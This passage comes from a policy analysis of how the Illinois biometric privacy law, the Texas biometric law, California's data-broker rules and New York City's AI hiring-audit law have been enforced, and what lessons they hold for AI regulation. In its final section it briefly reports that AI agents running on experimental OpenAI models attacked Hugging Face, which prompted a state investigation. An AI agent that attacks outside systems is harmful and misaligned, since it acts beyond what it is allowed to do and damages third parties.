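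Clay and the other plaintiffs replied that if *Cothron* made each scan a separate violation, the amendment turned thousands of violations into one and wiped out claims they already had. Brennan answered that *Cothron* was about when claims arise, because the issue there was whether the plaintiff had sued in time. Section 15 does not contain the word "violation". Since the Illinois Supreme Court had also described damages as discretionary, no plaintiff had a guaranteed sum to lose. The judges also rejected an argument that applying the amendment to pending suits would be unconstitutional.

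The point about discretion is more convincing than the reading of *Cothron*. The Illinois justices wrote that "violations occur with every scan or transmission," and Brennan conceded that they sometimes used "claim" and "violation" interchangeably. A state judge could reasonably read the opinion to mean that each scan or transmission is a separate violation.

State judges are free to disagree with *Clay*, because a federal court deciding a question of Illinois law is only predicting what the Illinois Supreme Court would hold. Shook, Hardy & Bacon reports that, before *Clay*, several state courts had refused to apply the amendment to pending suits. As of May 4, 2026, no Illinois appellate court had ruled on the question, according to Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). The Seventh Circuit could have asked the Illinois Supreme Court,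 as it did in *Cothron*, but thought the answer was clear enough to decide the question itself. Vedder's *BIPA Bellwether* (2026) describes the reasoning as well supported but warns that the Illinois Supreme Court could still disagree.

*Clay* may also send more suits to state courts, which do not have to follow it. A federal court can generally hear one person's suit against a company from another state only if more than $75,000 is at stake. In her first ruling in *Gregg*, Bucklo found that the plaintiff could recover at most $15,000, so she dismissed his case. A class of 500 workers with $2.5 million at stake would fall short of the $5 million threshold for class actions. Jackson Lewis' *BIPA Cases* (2026) says courts may have to reconsider whether pending suits belong in federal court. An employer that wins the argument about damages in federal court could then face a state judge who counts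 every scan.

Very large classes can still expose a company to huge damages under either rule. In August 2026, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reported that the Seventh Circuit had refused to hear Apple's appeal against a ruling that let a class action go ahead. Damages could reach $32.5 billion without per-scan counting, at $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people. In October, a federal judge largely rejected Apple's attempt to avoid a trial, according to *Apple can't escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans* (Holland, 2026).

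### Why filings fell

Plaintiffs filed 362 BIPA class actions in 2022, 417 in 2023 and 427 in 2024, according to figures from Duane Morris that Legal Newsline published. In 2025, the first full year after the amendment, they filed 150, a fall of 65 percent. Duane Morris attributes the fall largely to the amendment. If the firm is right, the amount a plaintiff can recover strongly affects how many suits are filed.

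The theory is plausible because most plaintiffs' lawyers are paid from what they win. Suppose the threat of per-scan damages let a lawyer settle for $900 per worker, the median for workplace cases in the Edgeworth data. A class of 500 would receive $450,000, and a one-third fee would be $150,000. If employers now offer $300 per worker, the fee falls to $50,000, which may not cover the work. Suits over one worker's scans would lose nearly all their value, but these figures count only class actions.

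The earlier figures give reason to doubt that filings closely follow potential damages. *Cothron* confirmed that damages could grow with every scan, yet filings rose only 15 percent in 2023, and *Tims* probably caused some of that increase by settling that plaintiffs had five years to sue. A state appellate court had already adopted the per-scan reading in 2021, so lawyers may have expected *Cothron*, which would help explain the small rise.

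Better compliance could also explain the fall in filings. Consent forms are cheap, and after years of publicity about BIPA suits, fewer employers may have been scanning workers without one. But better compliance alone should have caused a gradual decline, and filings rose slightly in 2024 before collapsing.

The five-year limit could cause a sudden drop in lawsuits even if employers had complied gradually. Suppose the firm with 500 workers read about *Rosenbach* and collected signed releases in March 2019. The workers could sue over earlier scans only until March 2024. If many employers changed their practices in the months after *Rosenbach*, many old claims would have expired in 2024, at about the time the legislature changed the law. On this account, some of the lawsuits in 2023 and 2024 were filed before time ran out on violations that had stopped years earlier.

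Duane Morris itself reports that plaintiffs' lawyers moved to "potentially more lucrative statutory schemes." Lower damages may have reduced BIPA filings by prompting this move. The move would be a separate explanation only if the other statutes had become more attractive for reasons unrelated to BIPA's lower damages. Privacy class settlements outside BIPA fell by about 60 percent in 2025, to nearly $802 million, which gives no sign of a boom elsewhere. But settlements mostly reflect suits from earlier years, so they are a poor guide to 2025 filings.

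Some of the drop may also be due to timing. The legislature passed the amendment in May 2024, more than two months before it took effect. Lawyers with time-clock cases had good reason to file before August, since several judges would later exempt pending suits from the new limit. A rush to file would have raised the total for 2024 and lowered it for 2025.

Distinguishing between these explanations would require more detailed figures than the yearly totals. If the amendment caused the fall, filings should have dropped soon after August 2, 2024, and suits over time clocks should have dropped much more than suits over a single scan, whose value the amendment did not change. If old claims were expiring, complaints from 2023 and early 2024 should mostly concern scans that had stopped around 2019. Given the size and timing of the drop, the amendment likely caused a good part of it, but 65 percent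 probably overstates its effect.

The totals also don't show whether companies obeyed the law more in 2025 than in 2024. A firm that still scans its workers without consent does not appear in them unless someone sues. In the H/p formula, the amendment cut the sanction S, and if violations stayed the same, the fall in filings means that p fell too. Both changes lower the expected penalty for breaking the law, so violations could have risen while suits fell. The firm with 500 workers could still owe $2.5 million, far more than the cost of collecting 500 signatures, but that deters the firm only if it thinks someone might sue.

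In *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, Maatman, Ryan and Zmick (2026) expect *Clay* to discourage further suits. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts also expect the ruling to lower settlements. Total BIPA settlements fell from more than $206 million in 2024 to $136.6 million in 2025, before the appeals court ruled.

### Defining a violation

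If a legislature sets damages "for each violation" without defining a violation, courts will have to define it years later. Illinois clarified its law in 2024 with only two short subsections, but by then employers had spent years not knowing whether a missing form could cost them thousands of dollars or billions. California's and Oregon's chatbot laws also award $1,000 per violation, so a similar dispute could arise there.

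The best unit for counting damages depends on the harm. Counting people makes sense where most of the harm happens once, as when a worker loses control of her fingerprint. Where each repetition causes new harm, a per-person rule would let a company repeat the violation without owing more, so the law might count days or incidents instead. Drafters should also decide whether one person can recover separately for breaches of different duties, and whether the sum is fixed or only a maximum. If they later change the unit, they can specify in one sentence whether the change applies to pending suits. Illinois did not do this when it changed its unit, and state appellate courts had still not settled the question 21 months later.

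## What companies did in response to the Illinois suits

Supporters of private suits predict that companies will obey a law more often if individuals can enforce it. No published study seems to have measured how many companies obeyed BIPA before and after the suits, or compared compliance in Illinois with compliance in states that have similar rules but no private suits. The datasets from Harger and from Fensom and colleagues cover lawsuits but not compliance.

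According to public records, some companies obtained consent and published retention policies, while others changed or ended a practice everywhere or withheld a product or feature from Illinois. Companies also tried to shift the cost to someone else and lobbied to amend the law, but neither step by itself ends a violation.

### Consent forms and published policies

An employer with a fingerprint clock can comply fairly easily. D. Reed Freeman, a lawyer at ArentFox Schiff, told Legal Dive, a news site for corporate lawyers, that compliance isn't difficult. He thinks the trickiest part is listing where a company collects biometric data, because the company may not realize that, for example, a virtual makeup tool could count as scanning faces.

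Law firms have sent out compliance checklists. *Biometric Backlash* (2025), by the firm Epstein Becker & Green in the National Law Review, advises companies to train the managers who set up time clocks and to check that old data gets deleted. This advice shows that lawyers took the suits seriously, but it doesn't show how many clients followed it.

Few companies have publicly described adopting consent forms. White Castle began asking for consent in 2018, according to the employee who sued it. Filings had begun to rise a year earlier, so the suits may have prompted the change. Thousands of other employers could have done the same without announcing it, since they had no reason to. The public record therefore probably understates this response and overstates product withdrawals, which make the news.

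### Facebook's face recognition system

Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature compared faces in uploaded photos with stored numerical descriptions of people's faces, called face templates, and suggested names for the people it recognized. The class action covered Illinois users for whom Facebook had created and stored a template after June 7, 2011, according to the Texas television station KCEN.

In 2019 a federal appeals court let the case continue. The court noted that Facebook or others could use the templates to identify someone in a surveillance photo (Yew and Xiang, 2022, *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies*). Facebook agreed to pay $650 million, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in February 2021.

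In 2019, after the Illinois suit, Facebook stopped suggesting friends to tag and began recognizing only people who had opted in, according to DW's *Facebook to end its facial recognition system*. More than a third of its daily users opted in. In November 2021, Facebook announced that it would shut down its whole facial recognition system and delete more than a billion face templates.

Jerome Pesenti, the company's vice president for AI, gave the reasons in a blog post, *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* (2021). He cited "growing societal concerns" and the lack of clear rules from regulators, and did not mention BIPA or the settlement. He acknowledged that automatic photo descriptions for blind users would no longer name the people pictured. The system had been able to identify people in about 4 percent of photos. The company planned to keep using face recognition for narrower purposes,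 such as unlocking an account or verifying identity for a financial product.

Pesenti's silence about the suit is weak evidence against its influence, because a company has little reason to credit the people who sued it. But other explanations for the shutdown are plausible. Forrester, a research and consulting firm, points out in *Facebook Shuts Down Face Recognition System On Its Platform* that Facebook had also paid billions in penalties to public authorities. It suggests that, with users' trust falling, the feature may no longer have been worth its cost.

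The opt-in system also left a legal problem, because to find the people who had agreed, the software had to examine the other faces in a photo, including those of people who had never agreed. But Facebook could have dealt with that problem by turning the system off only in Illinois. The suit probably explains most of the 2019 change, which addressed the plaintiffs' complaint about consent. It likely contributed to the 2021 shutdown as well, but it does not explain why Facebook shut the system down worldwide.

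### Clearview AI

Clearview's whole business is face recognition, which was only one feature of Facebook. The company copies photos from public websites and measures the faces in them, so that a customer can upload a picture of a stranger and find other photos of the same person. After The New York Times described the company in January 2020, people sued it in several states. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Illinois branch and four other groups sued under BIPA that May, asking for an injunction.

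Clearview and the ACLU settled two years later. Under the *Settlement Agreement & Release*, Clearview may never give private companies or individuals in the country access to its database, with narrow exceptions allowed by BIPA. For five years it also may not serve police or other state and local agencies in Illinois, and must try to filter out photos from the state. It agreed to let Illinois residents opt out of search results and to pay $250,000 in legal fees. A judge signed the order on May 11, 2022, according to the ACLU, so the five-year limits will end in May 2027.

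The Clearview settlement changed less than the ACLU suggests in *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies*, which presents it as proof that a strong privacy law can protect people. A clause on deleting old face data refers to the time before Clearview "ceased" selling to private customers, so those sales had already stopped. The same clause lets Clearview recreate the data it deletes, on the basis that it now works for government agencies and BIPA exempts government contractors. Federal agencies and police in other states can still use the database. But without the settlement's permanent ban, Clearview could have resumed selling to private customers once the lawsuits ended.

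A separate group of class actions sought money that Clearview did not have. Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years* quotes a court memo saying that investors' money and government contracts had dried up during the litigation. The mediator, a retired judge, thought the company could not pay even a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars.

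The two sides therefore agreed that the class would receive the equivalent of a 23 percent stake in Clearview if the company went public or someone bought it. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake, or demand 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the court's final approval. The plaintiffs' side valued the company at about $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth roughly $51.75 million. Class members living in Illinois would each get ten shares of the payment, those in California, New York and Virginia five, and all others one.

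The settlement put no new limits on Clearview's business. Two class members objected that it tied their compensation to the growth of the practice they had sued to stop. A bipartisan coalition of states supported them and wanted at least a nationwide right to opt out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025). A trial judge approved the deal in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit threw out the approval on July 13, 2026.

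Judge Hamilton objected in *In re Clearview AI* (2026) that nobody had represented the people who would get only one share. Hamilton did not reject paying victims in equity or settling without an injunction. All eight original class representatives had refused to agree to the settlement, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four others, which Hamilton called a potential "red flag." The case went back to the trial court, so the class still had no approved settlement six years after the first suits.

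The ACLU case permanently limited whom Clearview could sell to, but cost the company little money. The class action might have cost it nearly a quarter of its value without restricting its conduct. BIPA lets plaintiffs seek both injunctions and statutory damages. The power to seek an injunction seems to have mattered more here, although the threat of damages may have made Clearview more willing to settle with the ACLU.

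When California and Virginia began regulating biometric data, Clearview extended its opt-out program to their residents or stopped doing business there, according to Hamilton. Individuals generally cannot sue under those laws over the collection of their data, so the company sometimes changed its conduct without the threat of a private suit.

### Products withheld from Illinois

Several large companies have kept face-scanning features out of Illinois.

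| Product | Whose faces it may scan | Withheld from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Arts & Culture selfie tool (2018) | The user | Illinois and at least one other state | Yew and Xiang |
| Google Nest familiar face detection | Anyone in view of the camera | Illinois | Yew and Xiang |
| Sony's robot dog, Aibo | People near the robot | Illinois | Yew and Xiang |
| Meta's filters and avatars (2022) | Mainly the user | Illinois and Texas | Axios |
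| Google's Ask Photos | Anyone in the user's photos | Illinois and Texas | Engadget |
| Amazon Ring's Familiar Faces | Anyone at the door | Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon | Biometric Update |

According to Axios' *Meta to disable AR filters in Texas, Illinois* (2022), Meta, Facebook's parent company, said it was disabling the filters in both states to avoid "meritless and distracting litigation," although they did not identify anyone and neither state's law covered them. It promised to bring them back with a screen that explained how they worked and asked users to opt in. Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois* reports that Google confirmed its withdrawal but gave no reason.

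Private suits do not explain all of these decisions. Texas has a biometric law similar to BIPA, but only the state attorney general can enforce it. The Texas Tribune's *A Ken Paxton lawsuit is why Texans can’t access some face filters* (2022) connects Meta's decision to withdraw the filters to the suit the attorney general filed that February. Meta still offered the filters in Illinois more than a year after a judge approved the $650 million settlement, and withdrew them about three months after Texas sued.

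Nest's face detection and Sony's robot seem to have been unavailable only in Illinois. Texas had required notice and consent since 2009, so this difference suggests that private suits had an effect of their own. After Texas began suing large companies, Google and Amazon avoided both states, so companies may be responding to the chance of having to pay, whoever sues. Google's selfie tool fits this account less well, because Google was already withholding it from more than one state in 2018.

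Business groups say the missing products are a loss to consumers. Carl Szabo of NetChoice told The Record that the law's main effect had been to deprive Illinois residents of technology, such as doorbell cameras that recognize visitors, without improving their privacy. ITIF's *Updates to Illinois Biometric Privacy Law Too Small a Step* (2024) says that some companies have left the state altogether. BSA, a software trade group, blames private suits for the limits on where products are offered and wants only attorneys general to enforce biometric laws.

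Anja Lambrecht, a marketing professor at London Business School, makes the argument more carefully in Analysis Group's *Biometric Information Privacy Laws, Uncertainty, and Consumer Experience*. People differ in how much they value privacy, and some would willingly give a face scan to get a useful feature. A privacy law can leave those people worse off if it causes them to lose the feature. Lambrecht does not estimate how much the missing features were worth. She is affiliated with Analysis Group, which works on litigation.

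Privacy groups reply that a company that stops scanning faces without consent has done what the law requires. When Amazon announced that Ring's Familiar Faces would not be available in Illinois or Texas, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took this as a strong sign that the feature could not survive legal scrutiny there. EFF points out that the camera has to scan everyone who comes to the door, whether or not they have agreed. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Amazon (2025) defended the feature as "responsible innovation" that met real customer needs.

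Both readings are right about some products. A doorbell camera cannot easily get written consent from a delivery driver before it scans her face. Ask Photos has a similar problem, as 9to5Google explains, because the people in a photo are often not the user who accepted Google's terms. Withholding these features may be the only practical way to comply. Customers who want the features then lose them because of the consent rule itself, and they would also lose them if a strict attorney general enforced it.

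A selfie tool or face filter is different because the person it scans can usually tap a button to agree. If a company withholds such a product anyway, people lose something the law allows. Private suits are more to blame here, since large statutory damages and unclear definitions can make even a lawful product seem too risky. But a company that could have added a consent screen and chose not to is also partly responsible.

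### Unclear terms and technical workarounds

Yew and Xiang think BIPA has mostly led companies to keep face-processing features out of Illinois rather than build compliant ones. Xiang worked at Sony AI and Yew had interned there, and Sony is one of the companies that withheld a product. Their explanation, which does not depend on sympathy for Sony, is that companies tended to settle before judges had decided what the law covered, so other companies learned little from the cases.

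Shutterfly argued that its software only grouped similar faces and did not identify anyone. TikTok argued the same about facial landmarks, the points that mark the position of features such as the eyes and nose. Both companies settled before a court resolved the question, so a company designing a makeup filter could not learn from TikTok's $92 million settlement whether the filter needed written consent.

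The uncertainty can also discourage efforts to protect privacy. To blur the faces in a large collection of photos, software first has to find them, often by locating the eyes, nose and mouth. If this counts as a scan of face geometry, a company might need consent from everyone pictured before blurring their faces. Yew and Xiang contrast this with European privacy law, which exempts anonymized data and so gave companies a reason to invest in anonymization.

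Some companies tried to avoid the law by designing products so that the companies never held the data. Apple argued that it did not possess the face templates that its Photos app created and kept on users' phones. In 2021 a federal judge let the claim proceed because users allegedly could not turn the feature off and so did not control the data. On September 30, 2026, a judge held that encrypted face data in the cloud still counted as Apple's under BIPA, but removed one of the three classes from the case (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*).

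In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by Samsung phone and tablet users because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, as Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit* reports. Companies therefore have some reason to design products so that they never hold users' face data. Such a design may protect people better than a signed consent form does, because a company cannot leak or sell data it never had. But this limited guidance took years of litigation, and companies still cannot be sure which designs avoid liability.

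### Shifting the cost and changing the law

A company can also leave its practices unchanged and arrange for someone else, such as an insurer, to pay for any suits. But insurers have begun to exclude biometric claims from their policies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biometric Data Privacy Laws*. After the 2023 Illinois rulings, a lawyer quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, in *The rise of US state-level BIPA* urged companies to check that their policies covered biometric data. The exclusions should strengthen deterrence, since an employer without coverage bears the whole cost of leaving out a consent form. An insurer that does offer coverage could have a similar effect by asking to see the consent forms before issuing a policy.

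An employer can also ask the maker of its time clock for an indemnity, a promise to pay if workers sue. An indemnity could improve compliance if it led the maker to build a consent screen into every clock. Most of these contracts are private, so it is unclear how often employers obtain one.

An arbitration clause is more likely to weaken deterrence. Suppose the warehouse with 800 workers requires each worker to take any dispute individually to a private arbitrator. As a class, the workers could have claimed $800,000 for negligent violations. If only 5 percent file individual claims, the warehouse risks $40,000 plus legal and arbitration fees, and may decide it can afford to ignore the law. Union contracts can also keep claims out of court. The Illinois Supreme Court has held that federal labor law displaces some BIPA claims by unionized workers, and The National Law Review reports that this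 defense has ended several suits.

Lobbying to change the law began well before the largest verdicts. In 2016, a year after the first suits against Facebook and Shutterfly, an amendment to an Illinois bill would have excluded from the law any data scanned from photographs, removing the basis for many claims against photo services. Consumer and privacy groups urged a state senator to reject it, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2016). The ACLU of Illinois' *Harmful BIPA Bills Factsheet* lists ten other bills that would have eliminated the private right of action.

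The Chicagoland Chamber of Commerce said that after the Illinois Supreme Court's later rulings, a coalition that included hospitals, retailers, truckers and the technology group TechNet asked legislators to require proof of actual harm. In 2024 legislators limited repeat damages but did not add the harm requirement. The next year the Chamber of Progress asked for further changes, arguing that BIPA was holding back the benefits of AI, according to Biometric Update's *Illinois business community fighting for further reform of biometrics regulation*.

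### How a study could measure compliance

A researcher could compare Illinois with Texas, because both states require notice and consent but only Illinois allows private suits. The best measure would be the share of employers with fingerprint clocks that get consent before the first scan. Surveys of workers or records from time-clock manufacturers could supply it. The *Rosenbach* decision in January 2019 would be a good point at which to split the data, because it made suits much more valuable in Illinois and did not change Texas law.

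The estimated effect of the increased threat of suits would be

(Illinois after − Illinois before) − (Texas after − Texas before).

Suppose the share of employers that get consent rises from 20 to 70 percent in Illinois and from 20 to 35 percent in Texas. The increase is 50 percentage points in Illinois and 15 in Texas, so the estimate is 35 points. Subtracting the Texas increase removes the effect of anything that influenced both states equally, such as national news about privacy.

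A national employer might use its Illinois forms in Texas too, which would make private suits look less effective in the study than they were. The study should probably cover only the years before 2022, when Texas sued Facebook's parent company. It should also count employers that gave up fingerprint clocks separately from those that kept them and got consent, since both groups obey the law but only the second keeps any benefits of the clocks. A second study could check whether compliance fell after August 2024, when Illinois reduced the possible damages.

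### Which responses AI developers could copy

AI developers can still withhold individual features from a state. Google blocked Ask Photos, which runs on its Gemini AI, in Illinois and Texas, but people there could still use the separate Gemini app for the same kind of photo editing, according to DIYPhotography's *Google Pixel 10 Ask Photos Feature Blocked in Texas and Illinois*. A companion chatbot company could similarly block users in a state that lets them sue, although some users would disguise their location.

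A model is harder to withhold from one state. A developer that sells access to other businesses may not know where the final users live, and once it has released a model for download, it cannot take back the copies in that state. Withholding a feature would also do little to avoid a frontier-model law, because these laws govern how the developer manages risks and reports incidents. The developer would probably have to stop offering its models in the state and lose all its customers there.

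AI companies are therefore more likely than camera makers to change their practices everywhere. If a chatbot company builds a suicide-prevention protocol for California, using it in every state may be cheaper than maintaining two versions. One state's private suits could then protect people across the country, but a badly drafted law there would also burden everyone.

AI companies and their insurers could easily copy some of the ways that companies and insurers shifted the cost of the Illinois suits. A chatbot company can put an arbitration clause in its terms of service, and insurers could exclude chatbot injuries as they have excluded biometric claims. But an arbitration clause normally binds only people who agreed to it, so it would be less useful against a business that was harmed by a company's AI agent but was never that company's customer. A court might also refuse to enforce the clause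 against a child.

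## How well public enforcers do on their own

Goldberg and Hansen want an attorney general to penalize recklessness before it causes harm, as a police officer fines a reckless driver before he hits anyone. This works only if officials enforce the law often enough. Several laws about data and algorithms leave enforcement to officials, and the enforcement records of those laws give some idea of how often officials act.

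### Texas and its biometric law

Texas passed its biometric law in 2009, a year after BIPA. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is up to $25,000 per violation, five times BIPA's amount for a reckless violation. According to the Texas Attorney General's Office, the first case under the act was Attorney General Ken Paxton's suit against Meta, filed in February 2022, almost thirteen years after the law passed.

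The case concerned Tag Suggestions, which Facebook had turned on for all Texans in 2011 and which had already led to the $650 million settlement in Illinois. Texas sued a year after a judge approved that settlement and settled for $1.4 billion in July 2024. It started about seven years after the Illinois plaintiffs but finished in two and a half years, compared with almost six for them. The Illinois plaintiffs had made Texas's case easier by defeating Facebook's appeal and showing that it would pay. Texas has about two and a half times as many residents as Illinois, so the settlements were roughly equal per resident, at $45 in Texas and $51 in Illinois.

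Google agreed in 2025 to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle two lawsuits. The lawsuits covered biometric data, location tracking, and the collection of data from people browsing in "Incognito" mode, according to the law firm Bracewell (2025).

| | Texas | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric suits | Meta and Google, both sued in 2022 | More than 900 class actions in federal court alone by September 2024 |
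| Usual defendants | Two of the largest technology companies | Employers of all sizes, their suppliers, and technology companies |
| Facebook's photo tagging | Sued 2022, settled 2024 for $1.4 billion | Sued 2015, settlement approved 2021 for $650 million |
| Who receives the money | The state | Class members, with a median of $900 each in workplace settlements |
| Lawyers' share | About 10 percent in the Meta case | Typically 20 to 40 percent |

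Individual Texans received no payment from the Meta settlement, whereas members of an Illinois class action would have. Meta pays the state over five years, and the attorney general's office did not say where the money would go, according to The Texas Tribune (2024).

It is less clear which state did more to change companies' behavior. Meta announced the end of its face recognition system in November 2021, three months before Texas sued, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas* (2024) notes. But the Texas judgment forbids Meta to violate the biometric law and sets procedures for Meta to notify the attorney general of planned or current conduct involving biometric data, according to Vinson & Elkins' *Texas Biometrics Case Highlights Need for Consent*. Advance notice could help the attorney general's office, which took eleven years to sue over Tag Suggestions.

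The Google settlement seems to have changed less. In Bloomberg Law's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (2025), a Google spokesman said the claims were old and concerned policies "we have long since changed." He also told ProPublica that the deal would put no new restrictions on the company. Forty other states had settled similar location claims against Google in 2022 for a total of $392 million. They received much less per state, but Google had to make new disclosures, limit its sharing of location data with advertisers and report on its compliance every year.

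The Texas suits have had more effect than their settlement terms suggest, since Meta, Google and Amazon have all withheld face-scanning features from Texas. But these are large companies with products millions of people use. Starting in 2009, Texas went almost thirteen years without bringing a case under the act against anyone, and it has since brought none against a business like a warehouse that scans its workers' fingerprints without consent. Opponents of private suits may consider this sensible, because fingerprint time clocks did little harm. Supporters would reply that the legislature required consent from small companies too, and that the requirement was nearly voluntary for them.

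### Private lawyers in public cases

Texas relied on private law firms to win these settlements. Two firms handled the Meta case for a share of the proceeds and billed the state $136 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Keller Postman, McKool Smith Bill Texas $136 Million in Meta Win* (2024). Keller Postman recorded about 28,000 hours, and McKool Smith about half as many. A third firm, Norton Rose Fulbright, billed $156.5 million for the two Google cases.

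Paxton told legislators that his office could not match the resources of companies like Meta. But his office has more than 700 lawyers, and a former head of the national association of attorneys general told ProPublica that large states do not usually need outside help. If Paxton is right, even one of the country's largest public enforcers could not take on Meta alone.

Paying a private firm a percentage of the settlement brings back part of the problem that public enforcement is supposed to solve, because the firm has the same reason as a class-action lawyer to prefer rich defendants and large payments. Darren McCarty, who once led civil litigation in Paxton's office, told ProPublica that private lawyers tend to concentrate on the money and not on the terms that would protect residents. Marc Zwillinger, who defends companies, says in Bloomberg Law's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate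 Big Privacy Settlements* that suits by attorneys general and by private plaintiffs are "becoming the same."

When a state hires private lawyers, an elected official still decides whether to sue and can turn down a bad settlement, unlike in a private suit. The lawyers also cost less, because the Texas contracts paid them the lower of a percentage of the recovery or four times their hourly bill. But ProPublica found that several of the firms had personal or political ties to Attorney General Ken Paxton, and Texas law did not require him to seek competing bids.

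The Texas results may not be a good guide to California or New York, two of the states with frontier-model laws. Paxton's office approved 13 contingent-fee contracts from 2015 on, while the attorneys general of California and New York signed none.

### California's data brokers

Data brokers collect and sell personal information about people they do not deal with directly. California requires them to register with the state, to honor requests such as those to delete a person's data, and to post how many requests they received in the previous year. A resident whose request a broker ignores generally cannot sue, but she can complain to the California Privacy Protection Agency.

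Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Without Remedy*, checked whether brokers posted the required figures. They visited the websites of all 522 registered brokers in June 2025 and again 45 days after the July 1 deadline. A broker passed only if it reported all five required types of request. After the deadline, 9 percent passed and 45 percent had posted no figures. The researchers acknowledge that requiring all five types is strict, but only 53 percent of brokers reported even their deletion requests.

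They also inspected the request forms of a random sample of 250 brokers, weighting the results to represent all 522. They found that 43 percent of brokers gave people no way to exercise all six of their privacy rights, and 37 percent demanded proof of identity for requests where the law forbids it. One broker made users solve eight CAPTCHA puzzles in a row.

The researchers trace these failures partly to a 2018 bargain. A privacy measure with a private right of action was heading for the California ballot, and legislators agreed to pass a law without a general right to sue if the measure's backers withdrew it. Since the agency has limited resources, Gueorguieva and colleagues see "strong reasons" to add that right and let people combine their claims against brokers.

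The study is good evidence that many brokers broke the law, but weak evidence that private suits would have stopped them. All 522 brokers faced the same enforcement rules, so the study has no comparison group subject to private suits. The study also gives a different explanation for the missing figures. A broker can be fined $200 a day for failing to register or to delete data on time, but there is no fine for failing to post its figures. In the H/p formula, the sanction for this violation was zero, so a higher chance of getting caught would have made no difference. The legislature could fix that by adding a fine.

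The identity checks are more troubling for public enforcement, because the agency can punish them. In March 2026 it fined Ford $375,703 for making people prove their identity when they asked it not to sell their data. Yet more than a third of brokers were doing much the same in 2025, presumably because they thought a fine was unlikely. The Ford case came after the study's website visits, so brokers may have become more careful since.

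Private suits would probably help more with the identity checks than with the missing figures. People whose requests a broker has blocked know it and have the emails to prove it. A missing table of statistics harms hardly anyone, so almost nobody could sue under a law that required injury. A law that paid $1,000 without proof of injury would expose nearly every broker in the state to a suit. Four states now have broker registries. If one of them allowed private suits, researchers could repeat the website visits in all four and see whether compliance rose more in that state.

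### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that screens job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor each year to check it for racial and gender bias. The employer must also publish the results and notify applicants. The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

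For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents in late 2023, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit. By September 2024, a public tracker listed 25 companies with posted audits, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

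The 95 percent of employers with no posted audit did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgment or substantially assists it, and each employer decides for itself whether its software does. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might use one that it considers exempt, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation, a situation the researchers call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

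The same uncertainty would hinder a private plaintiff. A rejected applicant does not know whether software ranked her or how much weight the employer gave the ranking. Discovery could answer both questions, but she would first need enough evidence to keep a judge from dismissing her complaint. A register of covered employers, like California's register of data brokers, would help both her and the city.

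Private liability may have discouraged some employers from publishing. An audit showing that a tool favors one group could become evidence in a discrimination suit, while the city's penalty for a single continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below the usual warning level for discrimination, as one would expect if employers withheld bad results. This is some of the best evidence that lawsuits make companies less candid. But the lawsuits these employers feared were under discrimination law, so leaving enforcement of Local Law 144 to the city did not remove the problem.

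In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law in the law's first two years. Auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

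These figures allow a rough estimate of p, the chance that a violation leads to a penalty. If a quarter of complaints reach the department and it notices one problem in 17, about 1.5 percent of justified phone complaints would lead to a finding, close to the 2 percent in the earlier hypothetical example. The estimate is rough because the sample was small and the 17 problems were only potential violations. Most violations also never produce a complaint, which would make p lower. The city has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and better routing of complaints.

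A state attorney general may well do better than a city department with a narrow law and a disorganized hotline. But the department had the published audits and still missed most of what the state auditors found, so lack of information was not the only problem. Frontier-model laws will also require officials to read technical safety documents and spot their flaws.

### California's suit against OpenAI

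Only California's attorney general could have enforced a frontier-model law by early December 2026, because New York's and Illinois's laws do not take effect until January 2027.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta has been active on AI. In February, he was building an AI oversight program and investigating Elon Musk's company xAI over sexual images made by its chatbot, according to a Reuters report relayed by the blog The Criterion AI. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, while also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

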